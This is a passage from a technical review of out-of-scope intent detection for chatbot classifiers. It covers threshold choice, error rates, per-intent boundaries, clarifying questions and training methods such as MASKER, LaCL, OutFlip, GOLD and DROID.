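In Cho and colleagues' plots of scores for classifiers trained on half of BANKING77's intents, supported requests tended to score lower when the predicted intent was wrong. A low score can therefore mean that the request is unsupported, that the classifier has probably chosen the wrong intent, or only that the wording is unusual, and the threshold does not distinguish between these cases.

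### How many rejections are mistakes

At the 95% setting, Cho and colleagues' system accepted 6.67% of CLINC150's unsupported requests. Suppose it receives 10,000 requests and 10% of them are unsupported. It rejects 450 of the 9,000 supported requests and 933 of the 1,000 unsupported ones, so about a third of all its rejections are mistakes. If only 2% of requests are unsupported, 72% of its rejections are mistakes, although neither error rate has changed. In general, if $u$ is the unsupported share of requests, the share of rejections that are mistakes is

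$$\frac{0.05\,(1-u)}{0.05\,(1-u) + 0.933\,u}$$

| Unsupported share | Supported requests rejected | Unsupported requests rejected | Rejections that are mistakes | Unsupported requests accepted | Acceptances that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 490 | 187 | 72% | 13 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 450 | 933 | 33% | 67 | 0.8% |
| 68% | 160 | 6,346 | 2% | 454 | 13% |

The last row is less extreme than it looks. According to *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, about 68% of the test messages in Powerplay11, one of the three HINT3 datasets, are out of scope. With that mix, a system can score well by rejecting many messages. One method in the paper's comparison detected 95.0% of Powerplay11's out-of-scope messages but handled only 41.1% of the in-scope ones correctly. It still had a higher overall F1 score (73.9) than the paper's own method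 (71.0), which handled 55.7% of in-scope messages correctly.

The same paper reports results for a deployed assistant on 6,492 real messages that the company labelled by hand. When a fine-tuned language model made the final decision on every message, only 50.8% of the messages it labelled out of scope really were, so about half of its rejections were mistakes. That system differs from Cho and colleagues', but the result is a useful check on the arithmetic, which predicts that half of rejections will be mistakes when about 5% of requests are unsupported.

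The calculation also assumes that unsupported requests are as easy to reject as those in CLINC150. When Cho and colleagues trained their system on half of CLINC150's intents and treated the rest as unsupported, it accepted 26.6% of the unsupported requests at the same setting. If 10% of requests were unsupported, that rate would raise the mistaken share of rejections from 33% to 38% and the number of false acceptances from 67 to 266.

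### Who gets the rejections

In the earlier example with misspelled keywords, the total rejection rate rose to 8.5%. The designer can keep the total at 5% by setting the threshold on data that include misspelled requests, but the system can still reject some users' requests much more often than others'. Suppose 10% of supported requests are misspelled and the system rejects 30% of those. These rejections account for 3 of the 5 percentage points. The remaining 2 points come from the other 90% of requests, of which the system rejects only 2.2%. A misspelled request is then about 13.5 times as likely to get the fallback reply as a correctly spelled one. In the extreme case, the system could meet its 5% target while rejecting half of all misspelled requests and no correctly spelled ones.

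To find out which users the system rejects, the designer has to compute the rejection rate separately for misspelled requests, or for any other group of interest. Lowering the threshold until the system rejects only 5% of misspelled requests would make it accept more unsupported requests too, unless something such as spelling correction first raises the scores of the misspelled ones.

### Thresholds chosen on familiar data

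In the results so far, the threshold has accepted 95% of supported requests, as intended. Khosla and Gangadharaiah, at Amazon, tested whether thresholds chosen in the usual way also work on new requests. They trained RoBERTa classifiers on seven datasets, repeated each experiment ten times, and compared the four scores from the start of this report.

Researchers commonly use the same validation set to tune the classifier and to choose the threshold. Khosla and Gangadharaiah compared this with setting aside a random third of the supported validation requests and using them only to choose the threshold. Both procedures also used unsupported validation requests to set the threshold. The table gives the results on BANK77OOS, a version of BANKING77 with 27 intents held out and some unrelated requests added. Accuracy here is the share of requests that the system handles correctly, either by accepting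 a supported request with the right intent or by rejecting an unsupported one.

| Score | AUROC on new requests | Accuracy, threshold from tuning data | Accuracy, threshold from held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 90.6% | 79.7% | 79.5% |
| Energy | 92.3% | 81.5% | 82.0% |
| Cosine similarity | 93.5% | 52.5% | 83.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 94.2% | 71.6% | 83.4% |

Cosine similarity ranked new requests better than softmax or energy did, but its accuracy with the usual threshold was 52.5%. Rejecting every request would have scored 51.0%, because 2,080 of the 4,080 test requests were unsupported. The threshold rejected almost every request, including supported ones, so the average F1 score on supported intents was 6.0.

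Accuracy alone can hide such a failure. In the collection built from CLINC150's banking domain, 1,350 of the 1,850 test requests are unsupported, so rejecting everything would give 73.0% accuracy. With the usual threshold, the Mahalanobis score reached 75.4% accuracy, but its F1 score on supported intents was only 14.3. Setting the threshold with held-out data raised that F1 score to 83.2.

Khosla and Gangadharaiah suggest that the classifier slightly overfitted the validation requests because they used those requests for tuning. Their plots for CLINC150 fit this explanation. No supported validation request had a Mahalanobis score below −3,000, but a substantial number of supported test requests did. The held-out requests had almost the same distribution of scores as the test requests.

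Tuning can't be the whole explanation, because the softmax scores came from classifiers tuned on the same data and hardly got worse. On BANK77OOS, softmax had an AUROC of 87.9% on the validation requests and 90.6% on new ones, so there was no sign that the validation requests had become unusually easy. Cosine similarity had a validation AUROC of 100.0% on all seven collections.

The definition of the cosine score suggests a simpler cause. Khosla and Gangadharaiah compare requests with the validation set, which contains the supported validation requests themselves. Unless the program excludes such a request from its own comparison, the request's nearest neighbour is itself, with a similarity of 1.

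Suppose every supported validation request scores 1 and no unsupported one scores above 0.90. Any threshold between those values separates the two groups perfectly. If the search selects 0.99, the system will reject a new supported request that scores 0.96 and an unsupported one that scores 0.70. AUROC stays high because the supported request still scores higher than the unsupported one. When the held-out requests were used for validation, the nearest neighbour was presumably a different sentence, and the validation AUROC on BANK77OOS fell to 91.8%, close to the 93.6% on new requests.

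Something similar probably affected the Mahalanobis score. If the averages and the covariance matrix also came from the validation examples, those examples would lie unusually close to the averages, especially when there were few of them. RoBERTa's vectors have 768 numbers, so a covariance matrix estimated from 500 examples fits those examples far too closely. The F1 scores on supported intents follow this pattern. With the usual threshold, they were 14.3 and 58.1 on the two collections with 500 supported validation requests, and 88.0 and 86.4 on the two with 3,000 or more.

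Maximum softmax probability and energy depend only on the logits and do not compare a request with stored examples. A validation request used to choose settings but not for training gets nearly the same kind of logits as a new request. That would explain why these two scores lost so little.

The fix needs no new data, and the same precaution applies to other systems. Cho and colleagues write that the threshold usually comes from the score of a training example, and their system searches the training set for nearest neighbours. Anyone who uses training scores to set the threshold for such a system has to exclude each example from its own comparison.

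The held-out set also has to be large enough. If a designer uses 500 held-out requests to set a threshold that rejects 5% of supported requests, the true rejection rate can range from about 3% to 7% by chance. With 50 requests, the range is roughly 0% to 11%, which is a problem for assistants with only a few examples per intent.

Held-out requests help only if they resemble what users will send. Khosla and Gangadharaiah (2022) built two datasets to test whether systems still accept supported requests that come from a different source than the training data. They write in *Benchmarking the Covariate Shift Robustness of Open-world Intent Classification Approaches* that no existing benchmark for this task tested this. Brom's thresholds, set on clean requests, mostly missed their accuracy target on requests with typos.

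### What the threshold should maximise

Even with suitable data, the designer has to choose a measure for comparing thresholds. Larson and colleagues used overall accuracy on CLINC150, where the development data contain 3,000 supported requests and only 100 unsupported ones. A threshold that accepts every request therefore loses only about 3 percentage points of accuracy for failing to reject the unsupported ones.

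*Discriminative Nearest Neighbor Few-Shot Intent Detection by Transferring Natural Language Inference* (2020) instead proposes the sum of two percentages, supported requests handled correctly and unsupported requests caught. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues later used this sum for near-scope requests, and Khosla and Gangadharaiah also maximised it. Catching one more unsupported request in the development data adds 1 percentage point to the sum, while rejecting a supported request that was classified correctly subtracts a thirtieth of a point. A threshold that catches one more unsupported request can therefore falsely reject up to 30 more supported ones without lowering the sum.

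With this target, a RoBERTa classifier handled 92.9% of supported requests correctly and caught 90.2% of unsupported ones. Larson and colleagues' BERT classifier, with its threshold chosen for overall accuracy, had reached 96.2% and 52.3%. The encoders and training also differed, so the target does not explain the whole change, but most of it is the kind of tradeoff a higher threshold produces.

The sum penalises rejecting a supported request only when the classifier predicted its intent correctly, because a wrong prediction already counts as an error.

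It also contains a hidden judgment about which error is worse. Let $u$ again be the unsupported share of requests, $q$ the share of supported requests rejected and $a$ the share of unsupported requests accepted. If a false rejection costs $c_q$ and a false acceptance costs $c_a$, the average cost per request is

$$(1-u)\,q\,c_q + u\,a\,c_a$$

If we ignore wrong intents, maximising the sum of the two percentages means minimising $q + a$. That gives the lowest cost only if $c_a / c_q = (1-u)/u$. Maximising the sum therefore weights a false acceptance 9 times as heavily as a false rejection when 10% of requests are unsupported, 49 times as heavily when 2% are, and about half as heavily at Powerplay11's 68%. A designer would have no reason to choose these weights, because the harm of a wrong answer does not depend on how often users ask for something unsupported.

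Suppose a designer thinks a false acceptance is five times as bad as a false rejection and can choose between two thresholds. The strict one rejects 5% of supported requests and accepts 6.67% of unsupported ones, as in Cho and colleagues' system. The lenient one, with invented figures, rejects 2% and accepts 15%. The cost per 10,000 requests, in units of one false rejection, is:

| Unsupported share | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold |
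|---|---|---|
| 10% | 783 | 930 |
| 2% | 557 | 346 |

The strict threshold has the better sum of percentages in both cases, but at 2% the lenient one does much less harm. A designer who can estimate the unsupported share from logged messages can put it into the formula, along with a guess at how much harm each kind of error does.

### A boundary for each intent

A single threshold applies the same standard to every intent, although some intents allow much more varied wording than others. *Deep Open Intent Classification with Adaptive Decision Boundary* (2020) gives each intent its own boundary, and later papers call the method ADB. It represents intent $i$ by a centre $c_i$ and a radius $b_i$, and learns the radii from supported requests alone. The system rejects a request $x$ if

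$$\lVert f(x) - c_i \rVert > b_i \quad \text{for every intent } i$$

A request is rejected only if its vector lies outside all the circles. Suppose requests about lost cards lie up to 5 units from their centre, and balance requests lie up to 2 units from theirs. A common radius of 3 would reject many requests that describe a lost card in an unusual way. It would also accept requests 2.5 units from the balance centre, which probably ask for something else. Separate radii of 5 and 2 avoid both errors.

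Published comparisons seem to show a large gain. *Effective Open Intent Classification with K-center Contrastive Learning and Adjustable Decision Boundary* (2023) reports these F1 scores on BANKING77 with a quarter of the intents known. CLAB, the paper's own method, adjusts the boundaries further.

| Method | Supported intents | Unsupported requests |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 50.6 | 41.4 |
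| ADB | 70.9 | 84.6 |
| CLAB | 75.2 | 88.7 |

But the low softmax scores in such comparisons may be due more to the threshold than to the method. The ADB paper compared its boundaries with a softmax threshold fixed at 0.5, because it had no unsupported examples for tuning. Khosla and Gangadharaiah tuned the softmax threshold instead. With three quarters of BANKING77's intents known, softmax reached an F1 score of 64.5 on unsupported requests, close to the 66.5 the ADB paper reports for its own method, though their softmax classifier used RoBERTa and the original ADB used BERT. When they gave ADB a RoBERTa encoder as well, it scored 69.5, so a separate boundary for each intent still had a modest advantage.

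A well-chosen global threshold can also do better than separate boundaries. With held-out data, Khosla and Gangadharaiah's Mahalanobis score significantly outperformed both versions of ADB on four of the seven collections and was competitive on the other three. On the credit card collection, it was 93.7% accurate, compared with 87.2% for the original ADB. The comparison somewhat favours the global threshold, because only the threshold was chosen using unsupported validation requests.

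Separate radii may also make keyword reliance worse for some intents. If 96 of 100 training sentences contain "text", their vectors probably lie close together, and the learned radius will be small. "Tell fred that i don't have his guitar" would then be even more likely to fall outside it. This follows from how the method works, but none of these papers tested it.

*Estimating Soft Labels for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) combines boundaries with an extra class for unsupported requests. The system rejects a request if it lies outside every boundary or if the extra class gets the highest probability. To train the extra class, many researchers generate artificial unsupported requests by replacing phrases in supported ones or mixing the vectors of two intents.

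Lang and colleagues had crowd workers check 1,000 requests generated by a phrase-replacement method, and up to 39% still expressed a supported intent. A classifier trained to treat these requests as unsupported learns to reject requests that it should accept. Lang and colleagues then gave artificial examples partial labels, split between "unsupported" and the intents they resembled. For examples made by mixing vectors, on BANKING77 with a quarter of the intents known, this raised the F1 score on supported intents from 72.1 to 77.7.

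### A return to one threshold

More recent work has returned to a single threshold. *DROID* (Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues, 2025) combines the vectors of two sentence encoders and trains only a small classifier on top of them. The training data include artificial unsupported examples and unrelated questions. The system rejects a request if no supported intent reaches a probability of 0.7. Adding this threshold improved the F1 score on CLINC150's unsupported requests, while the score on supported intents stayed at about 91% to 92%.

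DROID's reported scores are far above those of the boundary methods. With three quarters of BANKING77's intents known, its F1 scores were 89.1 on supported intents and 91.2 on unsupported requests, compared with 86.4 and 67.3 for ADB. But the comparison may not be fair. Rashwan and colleagues add CLINC150's 1,200 out-of-scope queries, mostly unrelated to banking, to every test set. Yet the 67.3 they report for ADB is almost the same as the 66.5 from a test without those queries, which suggests that DROID and ADB were tested on different mixes of requests.

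The mix of unsupported requests strongly affects this measure. Suppose a detector rejects 10% of BANKING77's 2,320 supported test requests and catches 75% of the 760 held-out ones. Its F1 score on unsupported requests is 73. If the test also includes 1,200 unrelated queries and the detector catches 95% of them, the score rises to 88, even though the detector is the same. The added queries don't affect how many supported requests it rejects, so DROID's smaller lead on supported intents is probably the better guide.

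Rashwan and colleagues also give inconsistent accounts of how they chose the threshold of 0.7. In several places, they write that they used only supported validation requests. Elsewhere, they describe a validation set that also contained 221 unrelated questions, and a search for the threshold that best separated the two groups. The second account is more plausible because rejecting a supported request can never raise accuracy on supported requests. If they had used only those requests, a threshold of 0.7 could not have scored higher than a threshold of zero.

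Rashwan and colleagues name the fixed global threshold as a limitation and propose thresholds that adapt to the uncertainty of each request. They do not report how many supported requests the threshold rejected after the classifier had chosen the right intent.

### Asking instead of rejecting

A system can also avoid rejecting right predictions by asking the user what they meant. *Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification for Fast and Accurate Intent Recognition* (den Hengst, Altmeyer and colleagues, 2024) uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that returns a set of likely intents instead of one. If the set has one intent, the system answers normally. If it has two to seven, a language model writes a clarifying question. If it has more, the system asks the user to rephrase or hands the conversation to a person.

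To decide which intents belong in the set, the method uses labelled requests that played no part in training. For each one, it computes 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the right intent, then sorts the results. With 999 such requests and a target of 95%, it takes the 950th smallest value, $\hat q$. For a new request $x$, the set is

$$C(x) = \{\, k : 1 - p(k \mid x) \le \hat q \,\}$$

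If new requests resemble the labelled ones, the set contains the right intent at least 95% of the time on average. Suppose $\hat q$ is 0.80, so every intent with a probability of at least 0.20 enters the set. In the invented banking example at the start of this report, "shift a hundred bucks over to checking" had probabilities of 0.59 for a transfer, 0.26 for a balance and 0.15 for a lost card, and a threshold of 0.70 rejected it. The conformal set would contain the transfer and balance intents, so the chatbot would ask which one the customer wants and could settle it with one more message.

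The method does not prevent the opposite error in that example, which is accepting a request the system should reject. The classifier gave "Transfer my mortgage to my new house" a probability of 0.91 for a transfer, so the set contains only that intent and the system accepts the request. The guarantee covers only requests that match one of the classifier's intents.

A supported request with no keyword can leave the set empty. In the earlier example with 150 intents, "Tell my sister that I'm late" had a probability of 0.05 for the right intent and less for every other, so none would reach the same cutoff of 0.20. The published procedure has no separate rule for an empty set, so the user would get a clarifying question with no options.

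Den Hengst and colleagues tested the method on seven datasets, mostly with BERT. The table shows three of them, including Dutch data from a real banking assistant. The targets differ because the researchers chose the best setting for each dataset.

| Dataset | Target | Right intent in the set | Single intent | Clarifying question | Options per question | Too many intents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
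| CLINC150, supported requests only | 99% | 99% | 97% | 3% | 2.7 | 0% |
| BANKING77 | 97% | 98% | 73% | 23% | 2.8 | 4% |
| Dutch banking data | 90% | 91% | 25% | 64% | 3.5 | 11% |

On CLINC150, by asking one user in 33 a question, the method almost removes the need to choose between rejecting and guessing. On the Dutch data, even with a lower target, it would ask almost two thirds of users a question and ask one in nine to rephrase. The standard datasets are therefore a poor guide to how often a real assistant would have to ask. Den Hengst and colleagues did not measure how users react to the questions, and their method has no rule for when to stop asking them.

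Like the 95% acceptance target, the guarantee holds on average, so the misses can also fall mainly on misspelled requests. Variants of the method are designed to widen the set for harder requests, but den Hengst and colleagues got mixed results with these and used the simplest version in their main experiments.

Clarifying questions are also hard to combine with rejecting unsupported requests. Den Hengst and colleagues rejected a request when its set of possible intents contained more than seven. On CLINC150 with its unsupported queries, this rule detected unsupported requests with an F1 score of only 0.07, because even they rarely produced such large sets. Tuning with unsupported examples raised the score to 0.91. But the tuned settings enlarge the sets in general, and the researchers warn that using these settings in conversation would lead to many long questions.

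A "none of these" option might help by letting a customer who wants to move a mortgage reject both "transfer money" and "check balance". But the customer would not see that option when the classifier is confidently wrong, because the system does not then ask which intent they meant.

A threshold can also send doubtful requests to a language model instead of rejecting them. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* tested three such thresholds and a fourth setting that sent every message to the model. On the company's own messages, the overall F1 score stayed between 85.0 and 85.7 with a fine-tuned model. With the same model before fine-tuning, the score fell from 83.1 to 74.8 as more messages went to the model.

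## Training classifiers to use more than keywords

Adjusting the threshold or asking a clarifying question doesn't change the classifier's scores. To correct a classifier that scores "how large is the text on this page" above "tell my sister that I'm late", developers have to change what it learns. Training it on supported requests without the keyword should reduce false rejections, and training it on sentences that use the keyword with another meaning should reduce false acceptances. Both kinds of examples are expensive to collect by hand, so researchers have tried to make substitutes from data they already have.

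### MASKER

Moon and colleagues designed MASKER to reduce keyword reliance directly. It adds two tasks to ordinary training, and both need a list of keywords.

The cheaper way to make the list is to count words. With $n_{t,c}$ as the number of times word $t$ occurs in class $c$, $K$ as the number of classes and $K_t$ as the number of classes that contain the word, its score is

$$s(t) = \max_c \left(0.5 + 0.5\,\frac{n_{t,c}}{\max_{t'} n_{t',c}}\right)\ln\frac{K}{K_t}$$

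A word that occurs in every class scores 0, but a word that occurs only once, in a single class, gets at least half of the highest possible score. With 150 intents, such a word would outrank any word that occurs in 13 or more intents, however frequent that other word is. This probably explains why the method picked words such as "305" and "forerunner" from Amazon reviews.

The other way to choose keywords is to train an ordinary classifier first and add up the attention weights it gives each word across the training texts. This picked more informative words, such as "watch" and "chips", but it requires training two classifiers. Moon and colleagues kept ten times as many keywords as there were classes. The same rule would give 1,500 keywords for CLINC150's 150 classes, so an eight-word request could easily contain several.

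The first added task is masked keyword reconstruction. The program hides each keyword in a text with a probability of 50%, and the model has to guess the hidden words from the rest. If $\tilde{x}$ is the text with its gaps, $M$ the set of gaps and $w_i$ the word that belongs in gap $i$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{MKR}} = -\sum_{i \in M} \ln p(w_i \mid \tilde{x})$$

To fill the gap in "send a ___ to my sister", the encoder has to use the verb and the recipient. The classifier shares this encoder, so the vectors it uses should contain more information about the context. Training the classifier on the masked text with its usual label worked less well than training the encoder to fill the gap. But a request such as "tell my sister that I'm late" has no gap, so training on gap filling may not help with it.

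The second task, masked entropy regularization, hides the context instead. Each word that is not a keyword disappears with a probability of 90%, and the model should then be unsure which class the text $\hat{x}$ belongs to. The loss measures how far its probabilities are from an equal split:

$$L_{\text{MER}} = \sum_k \frac{1}{K}\ln\frac{1/K}{p(k \mid \hat{x})}$$

In the invented classifier with 150 intents, the keyword "text" adds 8 to one intent's logit. Given only that keyword, the classifier assigns the intent a probability of 0.95. The loss, which penalizes keyword-only predictions for being far from uniform, is 2.98. If the keyword added only 2, the loss would be 0.03.

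Sentences that contain both the keyword and context don't determine which should count for more, and training on keyword-only copies addresses this. For these copies, the derivative of the loss with respect to the logit of "text" is $p - 1/K$, or about 0.945 when $p$ is 0.95. Ordinary sentences increase the weights of both the keyword and the context, while the keyword-only copies mainly reduce the keyword's weight, so the context's weight should grow relative to the keyword's over time.

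The total loss adds these two terms to the ordinary cross-entropy loss, each multiplied by a small constant:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda_{\text{MKR}}L_{\text{MKR}} + \lambda_{\text{MER}}L_{\text{MER}}$$

Both constants were 0.001 for detecting unknown classes, so the downward push is weak. In the invented example, the downward push is stronger than the upward push from an ordinary sentence only when the classifier gives that sentence a probability above about 0.999.

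### What MASKER improved

The main ablation, a test that adds the parts of a method separately, used Amazon reviews in 50 product classes. BERT was trained on a quarter of the classes and had to reject reviews from the rest. It gave each known class a separate yes-or-no probability, so all the probabilities could be low at once. The table reports the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common.

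| Added task | Hidden words chosen by | AUROC | Equal error rate | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 80.6% | 25.7% | 84.7% |
| Reconstruction | chance | 80.5% | 25.4% | 85.1% |
| Reconstruction | attention | 83.3% | 24.6% | 85.3% |
| Uncertainty | keywords chosen by chance | 81.5% | 24.2% | 84.9% |
| Uncertainty | keywords chosen by attention | 82.6% | 25.0% | 85.0% |
| Both | attention | 85.5% | 22.3% | 85.2% |

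Reconstruction helped only when the hidden words were real keywords, which supports Moon and colleagues' explanation. The evidence for the uncertainty task is less clear, because random keywords gave a worse AUROC than real ones but a slightly better equal error rate. Classification accuracy hardly changed, and the difference between the first and last rows is within the variation between training runs.

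AUROC averages over all thresholds, while the equal error rate covers both errors at one threshold. Moon and colleagues also report how many unknown reviews the classifier caught at a true positive rate of 80%. If known reviews count as positive, as is usual, the share of unknown reviews wrongly accepted fell from 33.7% with a standard BERT classifier to 25.9% with MASKER. With half of the product classes known, it fell only from 39.3% to 38.5%. Gains were much larger when the unknown texts were of a different kind. For a classifier trained on newsgroup posts, AUROC for detecting sentences from film reviews rose from 87.0% to 98.6%.

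To see what happens when familiar keywords are missing, Moon and colleagues trained classifiers to tell positive food reviews from negative ones, then tested them on film reviews. Training with both tasks and attention-based keywords raised accuracy from 64.6% to 80.0%. But the uncertainty task with randomly chosen keywords reached 79.5%, so most of the gain came from hiding words in general. Because the test had no rejection threshold, it did not measure false rejections.

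Removing the influence of keywords altogether is not a good alternative. Moon and colleagues compared MASKER with a method that trains a classifier to correct the errors of a deliberately biased one. That method lowered BERT's accuracy on familiar film reviews from 92.5% to 90.3%, whereas MASKER lowered it only to 92.3%. Forcing the attention weights to be equal harmed both accuracy and the detection of unknown classes.

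The MASKER experiments used reviews, news and other general text, not requests to an assistant. A review that loses most of its context words may still have many left, while a short request may lose all of them. It is therefore uncertain how much MASKER would help an intent classifier.

### LaCL

Cho and colleagues tested their system, LaCL, on intent data. It uses contrastive training to group sentences by intent, with altered copies of the sentences to vary the wording, and has no list of keywords.

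The program makes two copies of each training request, one with the original wording and one back-translated, meaning that a translation model turns it into German and back into English. It then replaces a random stretch of characters in each copy with a mask symbol. Back-translation might turn "send a text" into "send a message", and the mask might hide the keyword in only one copy. Because both copies keep the same label, training on them can teach the encoder to place requests with and without the keyword close together.

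If $z_i$ is the vector of copy $i$ and $P(i)$ contains the other copies with the same intent in the current batch, the published loss is

$$L_i = -\ln \sum_{j \in P(i)} \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k \ne i}\exp(z_i \cdot z_k/\tau)}$$

The constant $\tau$ is 0.05, which magnifies small differences in similarity. Suppose the vectors have length 1 and the batch contains only two other copies, one with the same intent and a similarity of 0.9, and one with a different intent and a similarity of 0.5. The first then has about 3,000 times the weight of the second, and the loss is nearly 0. If both have a similarity of 0.9, the loss is 0.69.

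Because the sum is inside the logarithm, one close match is enough for a low loss. A training request without its intent's keyword could therefore have a low loss if it is close to its own altered copy, even if it is far from the requests that contain the keyword. This could happen often with CLINC150. In a random batch of 128 requests, the size Cho and colleagues used, a given request would be the only one of its intent about four times in ten.

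LaCL also uses all 12 of BERT's layers, while most detectors use only the last. It averages the token vectors in each layer, compresses each average to 64 numbers and joins the results into one vector of 768 numbers. A second loss penalises neighbouring layers when matching positions in their compressed vectors have a correlation of 0.5 or more, so that the layers contribute different information. The system computes the cosine score only once, from the joined vector.

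In the main experiment, Cho and colleagues trained on half of BANKING77's intents and treated the rest as unsupported. With a threshold that accepted 95% of supported requests, ordinary BERT wrongly accepted 55.6% of unsupported requests, compared with 35.7% for LaCL. With half of CLINC150's intents, the rates were 39.0% for BERT and 26.6% for LaCL. Separate runs on BANKING77 added LaCL's parts one at a time.

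| Training | Unsupported requests accepted | Intent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 55.4% | 95.1% |
| With contrastive loss | 39.6% | 95.7% |
| With all layers joined | 37.6% | 95.7% |
| With the penalty on similar layers | 35.1% | 95.7% |

More than three quarters of the gain came with the contrastive loss. The method of making the altered copies also mattered. Masking one copy gave a false acceptance rate of 48.9%, and masking both lowered it to 43.9%. Adding back-translation, which rewords whole sentences, lowered it only slightly further, to 42.9%.

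These figures all measure false acceptances, with the threshold set to keep false rejections at about 5%, so they do not show whether LaCL handles supported requests without keywords any better. Contrastive training reduced false acceptances, but Cho and colleagues did not count keyword errors before and after it, so it is unknown how many of the prevented errors were due to keywords. LaCL still relied on keywords after training on CLINC150, when it wrongly accepted the request for rental skis and wrongly rejected the message for Fred.

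### OutFlip: replacing the keyword

Classifiers can also be trained on artificial unsupported requests. *OutFlip* (Choi, Shin and colleagues, 2021) makes these by replacing one word in a supported request. It measures a word's importance by how far the correct intent's logit falls when that word is masked. For each intent, it lists the five words that most often rank as the most important in their sentence. If a sentence's most important word is on this list, OutFlip replaces it with a word of dissimilar meaning, chosen from the 1% of the vocabulary expected to raise the classifier's loss least. It keeps the new sentence only if the classifier still predicts the same intent, then labels it unsupported. It retrains the classifier with these sentences and repeats the process.

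In the invented example, OutFlip might change "send a text to my sister" to "send a kettle to my sister". The classifier still ranks the intent "text" first, because the remaining context gives it a logit of 2, compared with 0 for its rivals. The new sentence is a useful unsupported example, but because it removes the keyword and keeps the context, it does not teach the classifier that "text" can have another meaning. Training on it may even make the classifier depend more on the keyword, because the classifier learns to reject a familiar context without it. If so, OutFlip could increase false rejections of requests such as "tell my sister that I'm late".

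Choi and colleagues checked 200 of the new sentences made from ATIS, the dataset of flight requests, and found that 186 were correctly labelled as unsupported. Twelve of the 14 errors came from words wrongly chosen as important. Frequent names such as "Denver", which occurs in 797 of 4,334 requests about flights, can end up on the list of important words, but replacing a city's name can leave a request that the system still supports. In another case, OutFlip changed a request for the cheapest "fare" into one for the cheapest "airplane". The new request belonged to the supported intent for flights, but the classifier still chose the intent for fares, so the automatic check did not catch the error.

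The results depended heavily on the dataset. With a quarter of the seven Snips intents known, OutFlip reached an average F1 score of about 79, and the strongest of the other methods scored 69.5. Maximum softmax probability with a threshold of 0.5 scored 34, but comparing OutFlip with it is misleading because it could never reject a request. A quarter of seven rounds to at most two intents, and the higher of two probabilities can't fall below 0.5.

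On a Korean dataset with 48 intents, adding OutFlip to six other detectors lowered all six scores by 2 to 5 points when three quarters of the intents were known. Choi and colleagues blame the Korean word vectors, which reflected word similarity less accurately than the English ones. More false rejections could also explain the drop, but F1 averaged over all the classes does not separate false rejections from false acceptances.

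### GOLD: borrowing utterances

In *GOLD*, Chen and Yu (2021) start with real unsupported examples, equal in number to 1% of the supported training examples. For each one, they search other datasets for similar utterances, such as Quora questions and casual conversation. They then replace a user's utterance in the original dialogue with one of these. They add the new dialogue to the training data only if at least two of three existing detectors classify it as unsupported.

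A borrowed utterance will use a supported intent's keyword with another meaning only by chance, and the vote could remove the utterances that do. If the existing detectors rely on keywords, they will tend to vote that "how large is the text on this page" is supported, and GOLD will discard it. This follows from the procedure, but Chen and Yu did not test it.

GOLD's FPR@95 treats unsupported examples as positive, so it measures the share of supported examples that the detector wrongly rejects when it catches 95% of unsupported ones. GOLD is the only method in this group with a direct measurement of false rejections.

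| Dataset | Best earlier detector | GOLD | Training on all labelled unsupported examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR | 72.0% | 56.0% | 11.2% |
| FLOW | 75.4% | 60.6% | 62.5% |
| ROSTD | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |

STAR and FLOW consist of multi-turn conversations, and some of STAR's unsupported utterances are ambiguous. ROSTD has single requests and is much easier. GOLD would still reject more than half of the supported examples on STAR and FLOW if it had to catch nearly every unsupported one. The measure also does not show how many of the wrongly rejected examples lacked a keyword.

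The source of the borrowed utterances mattered more than the search for similar ones. On STAR, choosing them at random from the same mixed collection gave an AUROC of 85.3%, close to the 86.8% from the best search. Random questions from a medical dataset did much worse, with AUPR for unsupported examples falling from 43.8% to 24.5%. Chen and Yu conclude that the most useful examples lie close to the border between supported and unsupported requests. Unsupported sentences that share a keyword with a supported intent should lie there too, which is a reason to write them deliberately.

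### DROID: mixing vectors

DROID does not create sentences for its hardest artificial examples. Rashwan and colleagues take the vectors $h_\alpha$ and $h_\beta$ of two requests with different intents and mix them in random proportions:

$$h = \theta h_\beta + (1-\theta)h_\alpha, \qquad 0 < \theta < 1$$

Rashwan and colleagues label the resulting vector as unsupported in the training data. They use about 500 of these vectors in each pass through the data, along with 500 questions from SQuAD, a general-knowledge dataset.

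A mixed vector doesn't come from an actual sentence, so it can't represent a particular new use of a keyword. Suppose the four axes of a vector measure the keyword and context of the "text" intent, then the keyword and context of the "weather" intent. Typical requests for the two intents lie at (8, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 8, 2). An equal mix lies at (4, 1, 4, 1), and every other mix also keeps the 4-to-1 ratio between each keyword and its context. The question about the size of text on a page would lie at (8, 0, 0, 0), which no mix of these two can produce. Real encoders are less tidy, but mixing typical requests does not by itself separate a keyword from its context.

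Some mixes may also encourage false rejections. One in ten mixes puts at least 95% of its weight on a single request, so the classifier learns to treat a point very close to a supported request as unsupported. Lang and colleagues' partial labels address this problem.

DROID's high scores are weak evidence that mixing vectors helps. An earlier method trains BERT with the same two kinds of artificial example, mixed vectors and SQuAD questions. With three quarters of BANKING77's intents known, that method had an F1 score of 59.9 on unsupported requests, compared with DROID's 91.2. DROID's score was also high with only ten examples of each kind. The encoders made a large difference. With a quarter of the intents known, replacing the encoder adapted to CLINC150's text with a general one lowered the F1 score on supported intents from 90.8 to 65.6.

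The training data may also have included requests from the intents that the test treated as unsupported. Rashwan and colleagues list these requests in their table of unsupported training data. An earlier version of the work, *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification* (Zawbaa, Rashwan and colleagues, 2024), states that "unselected intents and synthetic outliers" served as out-of-scope examples. Elsewhere, both papers describe only mixed vectors and SQuAD questions as out-of-scope examples. If the training data did include these requests, the classifier had labelled examples of the intents it was supposed to reject as unknown.

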